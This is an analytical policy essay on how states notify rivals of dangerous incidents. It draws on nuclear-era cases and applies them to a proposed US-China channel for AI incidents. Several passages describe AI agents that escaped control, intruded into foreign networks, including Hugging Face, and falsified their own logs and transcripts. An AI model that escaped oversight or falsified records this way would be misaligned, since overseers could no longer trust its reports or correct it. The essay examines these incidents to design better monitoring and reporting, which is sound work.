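On 8 August 2019, an explosion during a rocket engine test at Nyonoksa, on the White Sea coast, killed at least five nuclear engineers. Two days later the two nearest monitoring stations, Dubna and Kirov, stopped transmitting. Bilibino and Zalesovo followed on 13 August, according to The Fiji Times. Webb counted only two of the seven stations still transmitting on that date, which implies that a fifth had also stopped. It was probably Peleduy in Siberia, because CTBTO head Lassina Zerbo announced on 20 August that Peleduy and Bilibino were working again and sending the missing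 readings to Vienna.

Zerbo published a simulation of the plume that the explosion might have released, which reached Dubna and Kirov on 10 and 11 August and Zalesovo on 13 August. The timing looked bad for Russia because these three stations went silent at about the time they could have measured the plume. But Bilibino, which also went silent, is in the far east of Siberia, outside the simulated area. A fault in a shared network could explain why it failed too, and so could an order to switch off more stations than necessary. Russian officials told the CTBTO that they had "communication and network issues". The Fiji Times reported that it was unclear whether Russia had tampered with anything.

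The silence concealed little. According to The Moscow Times, the CTBTO said on 10 August that four other stations in its network had detected an event coinciding with the explosion. Analysts at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies used satellite images and ship-tracking data, which showed a nuclear cargo ship, to work out that Russia had been testing a nuclear-powered cruise missile. A Kremlin spokesman appeared to confirm this on 21 August. By 26 August, a running log of the case at the University of Vienna (2019) had recorded evidence of fission isotopes, which pointed to a reactor accident.

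The missing readings might have shown which isotopes escaped, and so how the weapon worked. That gave Russia a possible motive for cutting the feed even if the radiation was harmless. Foreign governments could tell that the stations had stopped sending data, but not whether Russia was hiding a danger to them, protecting a military secret or repairing a cable.

A duty to report did worse in the same accident. When the IAEA asked about the explosion, Russia replied that the 1986 notification convention didn't apply because the site wasn't a peaceful nuclear facility. Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov also excused the monitoring stations' silence, calling the transmission of data "strictly voluntary" and saying that the CTBTO's mandate didn't cover weapons development. But that silence at least showed other governments which places and dates to ask about.

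### What a dark feed tells the receiver

The hazard game, with its 20 hazardous weeks in 100 and its action threshold of 0.5, can put a number on such a gap. Suppose the receiver now gets a data feed, and a sender who wants calm cuts the feed in all 20 hazardous weeks. If ordinary faults interrupt it in 4 of the 80 safe weeks, then

P(hazard | dark feed) = 20 ÷ (20 + 4) ≈ 83 percent.

The receiver disconnects its data centres. The sender has in effect sent a warning by hiding the evidence. That warning's false alarm rate is the rate of ordinary faults, here 5 percent.

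The unravelling argument applies here too, because a government that has been sending readings every day can't plausibly claim to have none when it stops, as it could if it had never shared its records.

A sender who foresees this has an incentive to make faults look normal. If the feed is also down in more than 20 of the safe weeks, a week without data is more likely to be safe than hazardous, and the receiver ignores it. A treaty that requires a feed should therefore limit how often the feed may fail. The limit has to be very strict when hazards are rarer. If only 2 weeks in 100 are hazardous, faults in just over 2 percent of the safe weeks are enough to hide every hazardous week.

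Extra sensors help to the extent that they fail independently. If two stations are each down 5 weeks out of 100 for unrelated reasons, both will be down in about one week out of 400. If both depend on a link that fails 2 weeks out of 100, they will be down together at least eight times as often. Russia's explanation named this kind of shared cause but gave no checkable details. *The Odds of Simultaneous Multiple Independent Detector Failures* (2019), a guest post on the blog Arms Control Wonk, called the explanation vague. A receiver could reasonably insist on a fault report for every outage, since a specific fault, such as a broken router, is harder to invent than unspecified "network issues".

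Late readings are less useful. The stations that resumed sent their missing data, which helps to reconstruct what happened but is no use as a warning. A delay also gives an operator time to alter the readings, unless the instrument seals them electronically when it takes them.

The public may also learn of a gap late. Signatories could look for the gap in the data from 10 August, but the public learned of it only on 18 August, when Zerbo posted a message about the two nearest stations. Russia then accused the CTBTO of meddling by sharing information with the public. If only officials who would rather not quarrel over it can see that a feed has stopped, the sender may face very little consequence for switching it off.

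### Telling the other side about missile launches

Routine notices between nuclear rivals began with a mixture of rules and discretion. The United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on nuclear accidents in 1971. Its text, in the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War*, imposes three different kinds of duty.

Article 2 requires each side to notify the other immediately of an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident involving a possible nuclear detonation. Article 3 requires the same when warning systems detect unidentified objects or signs of interference. Both apply only if the incident "could create a risk" of nuclear war, so someone has to judge the risk in the middle of a crisis. Article 5 covers other unexplained nuclear incidents and is looser still, since each side "may" inform the other when it thinks this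 is warranted. Article 4 leaves almost nothing to judgement because it requires advance notice of any planned missile launch that will go beyond national territory in the direction of the other side.

The two governments later built on the mechanical article. The 1988 *Agreement on Notifications of ICBM and SLBM Launches*, reproduced by the U.S. Department of State, covers every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, whatever its direction. The launching state must give the planned date, launch area and impact area at least 24 hours beforehand. It sends the notice through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, permanent offices in each capital that handle such messages.

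The drafters limited what a notice must reveal. A notice of a submarine launch need only name a body of water or a quarter of an ocean, and the launching state decides how large to make the impact area. A notice stays valid for four days, and a state that cancels a launch doesn't have to say so, so it is normal for a notice to pass without a launch. Launching without notice is a violation, and the other side's early-warning satellites are likely to detect it.

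*Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026), a history of such agreements, found no reported disruption of the 1988 notices. In 2024, Russia even notified the United States before firing its new Oreshnik missile at Ukraine, which Washington was arming.

### What Russia stopped and what it kept

New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear arsenals, required far more notifications. The two sides told each other when they moved weapons or changed their status, and they exchanged 25,449 notifications between February 2011 and 1 February 2023, or nearly six a day. If Russia sent half of them, at random times, a day without a Russian notification would have occurred about once in 18 days, and a week without one practically never. The United States would therefore have noticed that Russia had stopped sending them long before anyone explained why.

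In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START. The two sides had halted inspections in March 2020 because of COVID-19 and had not resumed them. Now the twice-yearly data exchanges and the treaty notices stopped too. On 29 March Ryabkov said that Russia had suspended all New START notifications, including test launch warnings, while the State Department said that it had received no notice of a change, according to Interfax's *U.S. State Dept says got no notice from Russia*. The Arms Control Association reported that Russia would nevertheless continue to announce launches under the 1988 agreement. In June the United States responded by withholding its own treaty notices, but it too kept sending launch notices.

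In its January 2025 compliance report, the State Department said it had high confidence that Russia had not engaged in large-scale activity above the treaty's limits in 2024, but that Russia might have exceeded the limit on deployed warheads by a small number for part of the year (quoted in Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces Under New START*). This suggests that once the notices were lost, satellites and other intelligence could still rule out a large violation but were less able to show whether a small one had occurred.

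This gap in the notices was also much less informative than the one at Nyonoksa. The Russian stations stopped sending data within days of a particular explosion, whereas Russia stopped all its treaty notices at once, in public, in a general quarrel with the United States. The receiver could learn almost nothing from that about any one weapon or event. A government that wanted to hide something could first find a political reason to suspend its notices.

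New START expired on 5 February 2026. When asked whether the two sides had agreed to keep to its terms, the White House press secretary answered "Not to my knowledge" (Tandon, 2026, *Trump urges new nuclear treaty after Russia agreement ends*). The leaders of the United States, China and Russia discussed nuclear risks in Shenzhen in November, but AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) called the resulting agreements modest.

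The 1988 agreement doesn't depend on New START. It has no end date, and a state must give 12 months' written notice to leave it. Alberque and colleagues infer that both sides have continued to comply since February 2026, because neither has accused the other of stopping. The lack of accusations is indirect evidence, but it is stronger than it would be for a secret event. Each side can see the other's launches and would have little reason to keep quiet about a missing notice.

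### Why launch notices have lasted

Alberque and colleagues conclude that narrow, clearly defined notices between two states last, while broad and intrusive schemes tend to fail. Their clearest example of failure is a data feed that the United States and Russia agreed to set up in 2000. At a joint centre in Moscow, 16 Americans and 19 Russians would work around the clock, sharing what their early-warning systems detected. The centre never opened. The two sides argued over taxes, liability and funding, and more seriously over American missile defences.

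Narrowness may be only part of the explanation. When a state is about to test a missile, both it and its rival want the rival to know that the launch is not an attack. The theory predicts that even cheap talk would work when interests are that closely aligned. The agreement has mostly required information that the sender was glad to give, so the long life of the 1988 notices is weak evidence that a state would keep sending notices that embarrass it.

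Notices can also lapse when the interest is weaker. The Hague Code of Conduct, a voluntary arrangement among more than 140 states, calls for members to announce missile and space launches. Russia began sending notices under it in 2004 and stopped in 2008, complaining among other things that the United States wasn't complying. The United States started sending them in 2010. Because members keep the notices confidential, outsiders can't tell whether either country still sends them.

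China has no launch notification agreement with the United States, but it does issue ordinary warnings to ships and aircraft before missile tests. These warnings mark a danger area but do not necessarily identify the danger. In September 2024, China also gave several governments, including the United States, advance notice of its first intercontinental missile test over the Pacific since 1980. Alberque and colleagues see this as a hopeful sign. But the notice was discretionary, so other governments could not have concluded anything if China had not given it.

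### An Indian missile in Pakistan

On 9 March 2022, India accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile, which flew more than 100 kilometres into Pakistani airspace and crashed near Mian Channu. It was unarmed and killed nobody. A Pakistani military spokesman described the flight at a news conference on 10 March. India confirmed the accident on 11 March, about 48 hours after the launch, and blamed a "technical malfunction" during maintenance (Kimball 2022, *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan*).

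A 2005 agreement requires India and Pakistan to give each other at least 72 hours' notice of ballistic missile tests. It does not cover cruise missiles. Pakistan had proposed including them and India had declined, according to the Pakistani think tank CASS. The Stimson Center explains that both countries saw ballistic missiles mainly as carriers of nuclear warheads and most feared misreading those launches. Including cruise missiles would still not have helped in March 2022, because that launch was an accident and India could not have announced it in advance.

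A separate 2007 agreement covers accidents involving nuclear weapons, but this missile carried none. The remaining option was to call by hotline. The two armies' directors of military operations have had a hotline since 1971, and the governments agreed in 2005 to set up another between their foreign ministries. Alberque and colleagues report that India didn't use its hotlines to alert Pakistan.

India had every reason to tell Pakistan that this was not an attack, yet it said nothing for two days. The two countries' interests were close on this most important point, so Pakistan should have found a quick call easy to believe. Indian officials may have wanted to find out what had happened first, or dreaded the embarrassment. But the account they gave on 11 March still came before the facts were established. In August an inquiry found that three officers had departed from standard procedure,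 and all three lost their positions (Kadidal, 2022). A bare notice on 9 March that an unarmed missile had been launched by mistake would have been more useful than the fuller account two days later, and it would not have needed correcting.

Pakistan did not fire back, and both governments projected calm. But some Pakistani leaders still maintain that the launch was a deliberate provocation or a test of their defences. The 2005 agreement still covers only ballistic missiles, and the Stimson Center doubts that India has much incentive to extend it as long as India can call the misfire a one-off.

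### Comparing the arrangements

| Arrangement | Who can stop it | Can the receiver see that it has stopped? | Would an absence stand out? | Does the trigger cover accidents? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test-ban radiation sensors | The host state | Yes | Yes, readings are regular | Built for nuclear tests, but able to measure other releases |
| 1971 accident notices | The state that had the accident | Only by discovering the accident | No | Yes, if officials see a risk of war |
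| 1988 launch notices | The launching state | Yes, if it detects the launch | Only when there is a launch | No, only planned launches |
| New START notices | The reporting state | Yes | Yes, within days | No, they tracked declared weapons |
| India–Pakistan test notices | The launching state | Yes, if it detects the launch | Only when there is a launch | No, only planned ballistic tests |

In every arrangement in the table, the state that might want to stay silent can do so. The arrangements differ in whether the other side finds out, either because messages normally arrive so often that it notices a gap or because it can observe the event directly. The only arrangement written specifically for accidents has neither protection.

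AI companies' logs could support the first kind of check. They record ordinary activity continuously, so a rival that already received part of them would notice if the feed stopped. Without such a feed, a country whose laboratory has just lost control of an agent looks the same from abroad as it did the week before. A rule that required notices only after serious incidents would have the same weakness, because a year without notices would not seem unusual.

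The second kind of check is harder to reproduce for AI incidents. Satellites can detect a missile launch by its heat and light, but an escaped AI agent may be visible only to the owner of a network it enters, who may not know where it came from. Hugging Face noticed its intruder days before OpenAI identified its own agents, but it could not have known which country had failed to send a notice.

Control over an AI data feed is also more complicated than over a test-ban station. The station stands at a known site and measures agreed substances, and one government is responsible for it. An AI company could interrupt a feed as easily as its government could, and foreign officials might not know which had done it. The company also decides what to log.

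Worse, a feed from company logs might keep running and carry false data. A feed that passed on the records falsified by the Hugging Face agents could have looked normal throughout, leaving the receiver no gap to interpret. Arms controllers faced a related problem with the measurements that missiles broadcast during test flights. START I, the 1991 treaty that preceded New START, gave each side access to the other's broadcasts, restricted encryption and set out procedures against tampering. Those provisions lapsed in December 2009, and New START didn't carry them over. They also dealt with tampering by a human adversary, whereas an AI system may tamper with the records itself.

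The trigger is the easiest part to improve. Russia could say that the Nyonoksa site was military, and India's missile was of a type that the agreement left out. Both exemptions depended on the kind of object involved, but the neighbours were concerned about what had happened. The EU's claim to a report on Hugging Face had the same weakness, since it may have depended on whether one of the models was on sale in Europe. A trigger defined by the event, such as an agent's unauthorised entry into a foreign network, would cover a military laboratory's unreleased model as well as a commercial one.

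Governments would resist including their military laboratories, for the same reason that may have silenced the Russian stations. The 1988 agreement dealt with a similar worry by requiring notice of every launch but letting a country give a submarine's location only to within a quarter of an ocean. An AI notice could likewise give the time an agent got out and the kind of network it entered, and omit everything about the model.

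## What could bind rival states to an AI notification rule?

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents. The published terms don't require either country to send a notice, so the agreement is closer to a hotline than to a disclosure rule. It is still the best available guide to what two rivals with advanced AI programmes might accept.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

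The channel grew out of a stalled dialogue. The two governments held talks on AI in May 2024 and then none for two years, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. The National Security Council and the State Department led the 2024 talks for the United States. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* explains that Washington treated them as a specialised matter of security and risk management, while Beijing saw them more as a way to steady the whole relationship. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) announced that President Trump and President Xi had agreed to hold such a dialogue again during Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026.

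On 20 September the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Bessent didn't explain how this would work, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. The US kept its export controls on AI chips out of the proposal, and China did not immediately say whether it accepted, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*.

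Five days later the White House published a fact sheet on Trump's summit with Xi in Washington. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes its statement that the two countries "agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". (SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI.) China's foreign ministry announced the same channel the next day as part of an eight-point consensus, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was not clear which incidents would qualify or what the two sides would tell each other.

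In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the channel would let the two sides alert each other to serious incidents, and that he also expected them to compare methods of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Xi called for more coordination to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

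The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But no written statement released after the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. An unwritten disclosure rule would be nearly useless, because the two sides could remember its terms differently.

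By late November, neither government seemed to have published what would trigger a notice, the deadline for sending one, or which office would send and receive them. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times, had asked who would be at each end of the line. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December.

### A channel that nobody has to use

In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, provisionally recommend one way to fill in the details.

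The channel would be civilian, because military links are the first to be disrupted when relations worsen. The State Department could run the American side with technical help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main contact with AI developers. In China, the foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates AI. Staff would exchange technical facts about an incident and leave the question of blame to others. They would also use the channel regularly between incidents to keep it working. Notices would be voluntary, and neither state would take on any enforceable commitment.

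Elmgren and Koh define an AI incident as a single event in which an AI system endangers life or property seriously enough to call for an urgent, large-scale response. The attack on Hugging Face might meet that test. The breach of Australia's Medicare portal probably wouldn't, although a government would want to know if a rival's agent had entered its health records.

They argue, in part, that the existing lines between the United States and China work badly. The Defense Telephone Link, which connects the two militaries, requires 48 hours' notice for a call. Calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline went unanswered in 1999, after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and in 2001, after an American and a Chinese military aircraft collided near Hainan Island. China also left the defence link unused in 2022, when the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and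 again during the balloon incident of 2023.

In all of these crises, both governments knew that something had happened. The hotline failed in 1999 and 2001 because the receiving side would not answer, and a duty to send notices would not have changed that. A written notice would help more, since it arrives even if nobody answers. The rule could also require a duty officer to acknowledge each notice within an hour without commenting on it. A junior official could do that while the leadership was still deciding how to respond.

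#### Would a binding trigger be better?

Elmgren and Koh have practical reasons for keeping the channel voluntary. They worry that China might demand concessions in exchange for taking part, as it has with earlier arrangements, and a voluntary channel gives it less to bargain with. Neither country has a good domestic system for reporting AI incidents, and building one could take too long given the risks. And when both governments badly want to avoid an unintended war, even cheap talk should be believable.

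A firm rule also has a drawback that a voluntary channel mostly avoids. Suppose a government finds 100 intrusions by a rival's AI agents, of which 80 are accidents and 20 are deliberate attacks, and the rival never reports an attack. If it reports 30 percent of its accidents, 56 accidents and 20 attacks go unexplained, so an unexplained intrusion has a 26 percent chance of being an attack. If a strict rule raises reporting to 90 percent, only 8 accidents go unexplained, and the chance rises to 71 percent. A rival that simply hasn't found its runaway agent yet would then look like an attacker. The rule would need to let it reply that it was still searching. (An attacker could send the same reply, or claim an accident, so the rule should also set a date for evidence.)

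The argument for a binding trigger depends on incidents that the receiving state hasn't noticed. A government can infer almost nothing from silence on a voluntary channel, because the other side never promised to call. When India accidentally fired a missile into Pakistan in 2022, it didn't use the working hotlines between them, though it had strong reason to explain itself.

States could combine the two approaches by binding themselves to report a few mechanically defined events, such as an agent's unauthorised entry into a computer in the other country, and using the voluntary channel for everything else. This might find some support in China. In *習近平訪美｜華盛頓會晤勾勒中美人工智能共處新輪廓*, Li Yan, who directs an institute at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a Beijing think tank, suggests a mechanism for risk warnings and incident notices, with red lines around dangerous conduct.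 The 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents also mixed firm duties with optional ones, and the two governments later built on the firmest of them.

### Why a government struggles to bind itself

If an American agency hid an AI incident from China, China could not turn to any court to make the agency open its files. The International Court of Justice hears disputes between states only with their consent, and its cases take years, while a warning may be useful for only a few days.

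A government also can't easily bind its successors. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that "as long as you and I are in charge" the two countries would never have a problem, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Trump's term ends in January 2029, and the next president could drop an arrangement that rests on a fact sheet. A treaty ratified by the Senate would be harder to drop, although the United States left the WHO with a year's notice.

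Policy can change within one presidency too. Trump accepted the incident channel in September but said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reported that his administration restricted Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips in the week of the Shenzhen meeting. According to VOA, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations has said that September's modest results may be close to the limit of what the relationship allows.

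Secrecy laws give officials a respectable reason to withhold a notice. If an incident involves a military model, or an intelligence agency found it, sending the notice may be a crime. A rival can't tell whether an official withheld a notice to protect a source or to avoid embarrassment.

The government may also have nothing to send because its own companies haven't told it anything. In *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, Lizzi C. Lee and Simon Hedlin consider this the most urgent problem. Companies have no federal duty to report, and bills in Congress that would create one have stalled. The White House accord that leading AI companies signed in September commits them to finding and fixing safety problems, but it doesn't require them to report to a regulator and sets no deadlines. The administration's Super Intelligence Force is designing ways for the government to receive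 reports of breaches and cyberattacks, but it isn't a regulator and can't enforce their use. The main federal agency for testing AI has an annual budget of $15 million, compared with nearly $90 million for its British counterpart.

China has more legal power over its companies, but several bodies share it, including the Cyberspace Administration, the industry ministry, the science ministry and the state planning commission. Some of these bodies lack technical staff. Lee and Hedlin point out that many of the most experienced people work at private research institutes, which have no authority to inspect a company's records. China has no central AI safety agency with a specific mandate.

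### How many incidents would reach the rival?

Weaknesses in detection and reporting compound. Suppose a company detects 80 percent of its escaped agents and reports 70 percent of those to its government, which passes on 60 percent of the reports. Of 100 escapes, the government hears of 56 and the rival hears of about 34.

Once the company has detected an escape, the required notice has a 42 percent chance (0.7 × 0.6) of reaching the rival, which is the rule reliability. But the rival can't distinguish an undetected escape from a hidden one, so it has to judge silence by the lower figure of 34 percent.

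In the hazard game, a state with a suspicious rival had to report at least a third of its hazards before its silence was reassuring. This chain barely meets that minimum. If an unprepared disaster would do twice as much damage, the minimum rises to 78 percent, and each of the three steps would have to work about 92 percent of the time. These percentages are invented, but they can be used to compare devices that might improve the chain.

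#### Laws that bind companies and officials

Congress could require companies to report a defined event to a federal agency within 24 hours, and require the agency to notify the rival state within another 24. The second duty matters most if the agency needs no one else's approval to notify. Under the International Health Regulations, many national offices had to get clearance from several people before they could notify the WHO.

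If the law raises company reporting from 70 to 90 percent and changes nothing else, the rival hears of 43 escapes in 100. If the government also passes on 90 percent of what it receives, the rival hears of 65.

A company can evade the law by not looking for incidents or by describing them as something else. A president can claim a national security exemption, and a legislature can repeal the law. The rival would see a repeal but not a secret exemption. An American official who suppressed a notice would risk exposure by colleagues, the press or Congress, which makes breaking the law riskier than breaking a diplomatic promise. In China, where the Communist Party controls the courts and the press, a similar law would constrain companies much more than the leadership. Identical laws could therefore make the American promise more credible than the Chinese one.

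#### Reports that skip the government

The weakest step in the example is the government's. A treaty could remove it by requiring companies to send each report to both governments at the same time, or to a third party that forwards it. If 90 percent of companies comply, the rival hears of 72 of every 100 escapes, and rule reliability is 90 percent.

The home government could still order a company not to report, but it would have to do so before the report went out, and it would need the company's help. If companies also had to report every month whether or not anything had happened, the rival would notice a missing report.

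American companies are unlikely to report their failures directly to the Chinese government. The Straits Times reported that on 8 September three US agencies accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" to copy the output of American models, and said the Chinese government probably knew. China called the charge groundless. A third party could ease this problem by checking each report against the trigger and forwarding only the agreed facts.

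Choosing the third party would be difficult. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said on 28 September that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, according to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026). VOA reported that Trump opposes any "globalist regulation" of AI. Both countries might accept a small technical office that they staffed and paid for together, but it could close as soon as either withdrew.

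Reports from developers also miss some incidents. Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can run the model, and Lee and Hedlin note that the developer then knows much less about how people use it. This affects China especially, because its companies are rapidly improving their open-weight models. The rule would therefore also need to require reports from the operator of the data centre where an agent runs.

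#### Independent monitors

Inspectors could work inside AI laboratories, or a neutral body could run equipment that watches traffic leaving large data centres. If such a monitor finds half of the escapes that the rival would otherwise not hear of, the rival hears of 67 in 100, even if nobody else reports more than before. If the monitor can see only the alerts from the company's own detectors, it can't find the 20 escapes that those detectors missed, and the rival hears of 57.

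A monitor also changes what officials choose to report. In the earlier example about disease outbreaks, a state did better by hiding an outbreak as long as the chance of exposure was below two thirds, so a monitor that finds half of hidden incidents wouldn't deter it. If the treaty doubled the extra loss from exposure, the threshold would fall to one half, and the same monitor would be just good enough.

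If the host government barred the inspectors, the rival would see it at once. But the government could instead let them into some buildings and move sensitive work to others, and the rival might never discover this. Monitoring does more than the other devices to reveal escapes that the company missed, but states have the strongest reasons to refuse it, because inspectors in a laboratory learn much more than whether an agent has escaped.

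#### Sealed records

A state may be willing to keep evidence that it isn't yet willing to show. Cryptography lets it prove later that it hasn't altered the evidence.

Every hour, a computer at the company adds a long random number to the latest log and runs the result through a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of characters called a hash. Changing a single character of the log produces a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct another log with the same one. The company sends the hash to the rival and keeps the log. Without the random number, the rival could guess the log's contents and test the guess by hashing it.

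If the rival later asks about a certain hour, the company hands over that hour's log with its random number, and the rival recalculates the fingerprint. The company can avoid sending thousands of fingerprints by combining them in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, until a single fingerprint covers them all. Cryptographers call this a Merkle tree. With 1,024 hourly logs, about six weeks' worth, the company can prove that one log belongs to the set by showing it with ten other fingerprints, without revealing the other logs.

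Sealing a log makes evidence harder to dispute afterwards, but it does not send anyone a warning, so it does not change the rule's reliability. The rival knows that the log exists, so a refusal to open it looks bad, as in the unravelling argument. Better evidence also makes reputation more effective, because the rival less often punishes an honest sender by mistake.

But a seal also preserves any false entries already in the log. Agents at Hugging Face falsified their transcripts, and if they had done so before the hourly seal, the fingerprint would have matched the false version. Sealing more often would leave agents less time to falsify entries first. The logging and sealing should also run on machines that the agents can't reach. Even then, a company can leave a server out of the system, and the rival would have no fingerprint showing that the server existed.

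#### Suspension in return for a breach

Without outside enforcement, each state can threaten to stop its own notices if the other hides an incident. Suppose each state has one reportable incident a year, and each notice loses the sender 3 points and gains the receiver 5. Each state then gains a net 2 points a year from the arrangement. Hiding one incident saves a state 3 points. If its rival always finds out and suspends its own notices for two years, the state loses 4 points, so it does better by reporting. If the rival finds out only a quarter of the time, the suspension has to last at least six years.

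The threat of suspension is much too weak for the worst incidents. If a notice would be so humiliating that sending it meant a loss of 30, the suspension would have to last 15 years even if the rival always found out, and 60 years if it found out a quarter of the time. It would have to last even longer for governments that care less about the distant future. Reciprocity can therefore sustain routine notices, but it can't be relied on to produce the notice that a government most wants to hide.

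Suspension also cuts the state that imposes it off from the other side's warnings, and governments use it in unrelated disputes. China cancelled several military dialogues after Nancy Pelosi's 2022 visit to Taiwan, and Elmgren and Koh say this made the defence link effectively unusable. A treaty could let states suspend only routine exchanges, and only over a named breach, so that emergency notices continued. The United States did something similar in 2023, when it withheld its New START notices but kept announcing missile launches.

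| Device | Rule reliability in the example | Escapes in 100 that reach the rival | Who can defeat it | Can the rival see that? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 34 | Company or government | Rarely |
| Law for companies | 54% | 43 | Company or government | Rarely |
| Law for companies and government | 81% | 65 | Company; government, by exemption or repeal | Repeal yes, secret exemption no |
| Companies report to both governments | 90% | 72 | Company; government, by ordering silence in advance | Only if routine reports stop too |
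| Independent monitor alone | 42%, or more if it deters | 67 | Government, by barring access; company, by moving work | Barred access yes, hidden sites no |
| Sealed records alone | 42% | 34 | Company or agent, by falsifying the log before sealing | Later changes yes, earlier ones no |
| Suspension | Little change for humiliating incidents | About 34 for those | Either government | Open suspension yes, hidden breach no |

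No single device reaches the 78 percent needed for the more dangerous version of the hazard. Combining the independent monitor with the law for companies and government would bring the total to 82 percent of escapes, and combining the monitor with direct reporting would bring it to 86 percent.

### The price of joining

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that an arms agreement needs enough monitoring to show that each side is complying, but that this monitoring may also expose a state's weaknesses to its enemy. They find this trade-off in the rivalries of the interwar years and the Cold War, and in the dispute over Iraq's weapons after the Gulf War.

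Incident notices reveal less than weapons inspections, but they can still give a rival sensitive information. If a laboratory reports that an agent broke out of a secure test environment, the rival learns that the laboratory has a model capable of it. If the laboratory hasn't yet repaired the hole, the rival may also learn where to attack. The first notice could leave out the technical method, to be shared once the repair is finished, but even a bare count of escapes gives some indication of how advanced a country's models are. Paul Triolo told VOA that the channel's survival in tense periods would depend on how well it protected sensitive information.

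Trump made the same objection in September, saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

The leading country may also have more to report. Evaluations over the past year consistently place Chinese models behind American ones, as Qian notes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, and OpenAI's agents were responsible for both of the intrusions examined earlier. Suppose the United States would have six reportable incidents a year and China two, and that with each notice the sender again loses 3 and the receiver gains 5. The United States would lose 18 and gain 10, while China would lose 6 and gain 30. The two countries would be better off in total, but the United States would refuse because it would lose more than it gained.

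A state gains from joining only if

(cost of sending a notice) ÷ (benefit of receiving one) < (rival's incidents) ÷ (own incidents).

If the United States has six incidents and China has two, the United States gains from the rule only if the sender of a notice loses less than a third of what the receiver gains. Omitting everything about the model from notices would reduce the sender's loss. The sender may also benefit directly if its notice stops the rival from retaliating for an accident. If that benefit is worth 2 per notice, the sender's net loss falls from 3 to 1, and the United States loses 6 in total and gains 10. China could also compensate the United States elsewhere in the relationship, although this would bring back the bargaining over concessions that Elmgren and Koh want to avoid.

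Either country could end up with more incidents to report. Chinese companies release more of their strongest models for anyone to run, and accidents with those models might count as China's. A country with poor detection would also report fewer incidents than it had, so its rival would give notices without receiving all the ones it was due. And American willingness to accept the rule may not depend much on how many incidents each side has. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead over China would be large enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks confidence in the American lead gives Trump room to approve the talks at all, according to The Straits Times. If that lead shrank, the United States might have fewer incidents to report relative to China but be less willing to report any.

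## When is case-by-case judgement better than a rule?

Even states that could bind themselves to a notification rule might do better to let their officials decide whether to notify. Officials with discretion can do whatever a rule would require, but can also depart from it when following it would be foolish. The economist Stanley Fischer explained in 1988 that this reasoning made it hard to argue for rules in monetary policy until 1977.

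*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) shows a problem with case-by-case judgement. One of its examples is a flood plain where, ideally, nobody would build. Once there are houses on it, though, a government that does what is best at the time will pay for dams and levees to protect them. People know this, so they build. If the government could commit never to protect the houses, nobody would build any. This can happen even when officials are competent and well-meaning, because they decide about the dams after the houses are there, when it is too late to influence whether people build them.

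Warnings have the same problem. In the hazard game, each extra false alarm looks worthwhile to the eager warner in the week it is sent, but sending them habitually makes all its warnings worthless.

A rule may work badly in cases nobody foresaw. Kydland and Prescott let policies depend on anything officials can observe, so no event in their model falls outside the rule. For real governments, they recommend simple rules, so that any departure is obvious, and procedures that make the rules slow to change except in emergencies. This advice suits monetary policy better than incident notices, because anyone can look up the inflation rate, but a rival may never see an incident that the sender failed to report. Also, most serious AI incidents are emergencies, so an emergency exception would cover most of the cases the rule was meant for. It would be safer to let officials withhold only the details,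 or to make them announce that they are using the exception, since the announcement would itself warn the rival.

### Incidents that match no trigger

AI systems change faster than treaties do, and an official can recognise a kind of danger that the drafters did not foresee. A list of triggers can make matters worse if the receiving state becomes less vigilant because it has received no warning.

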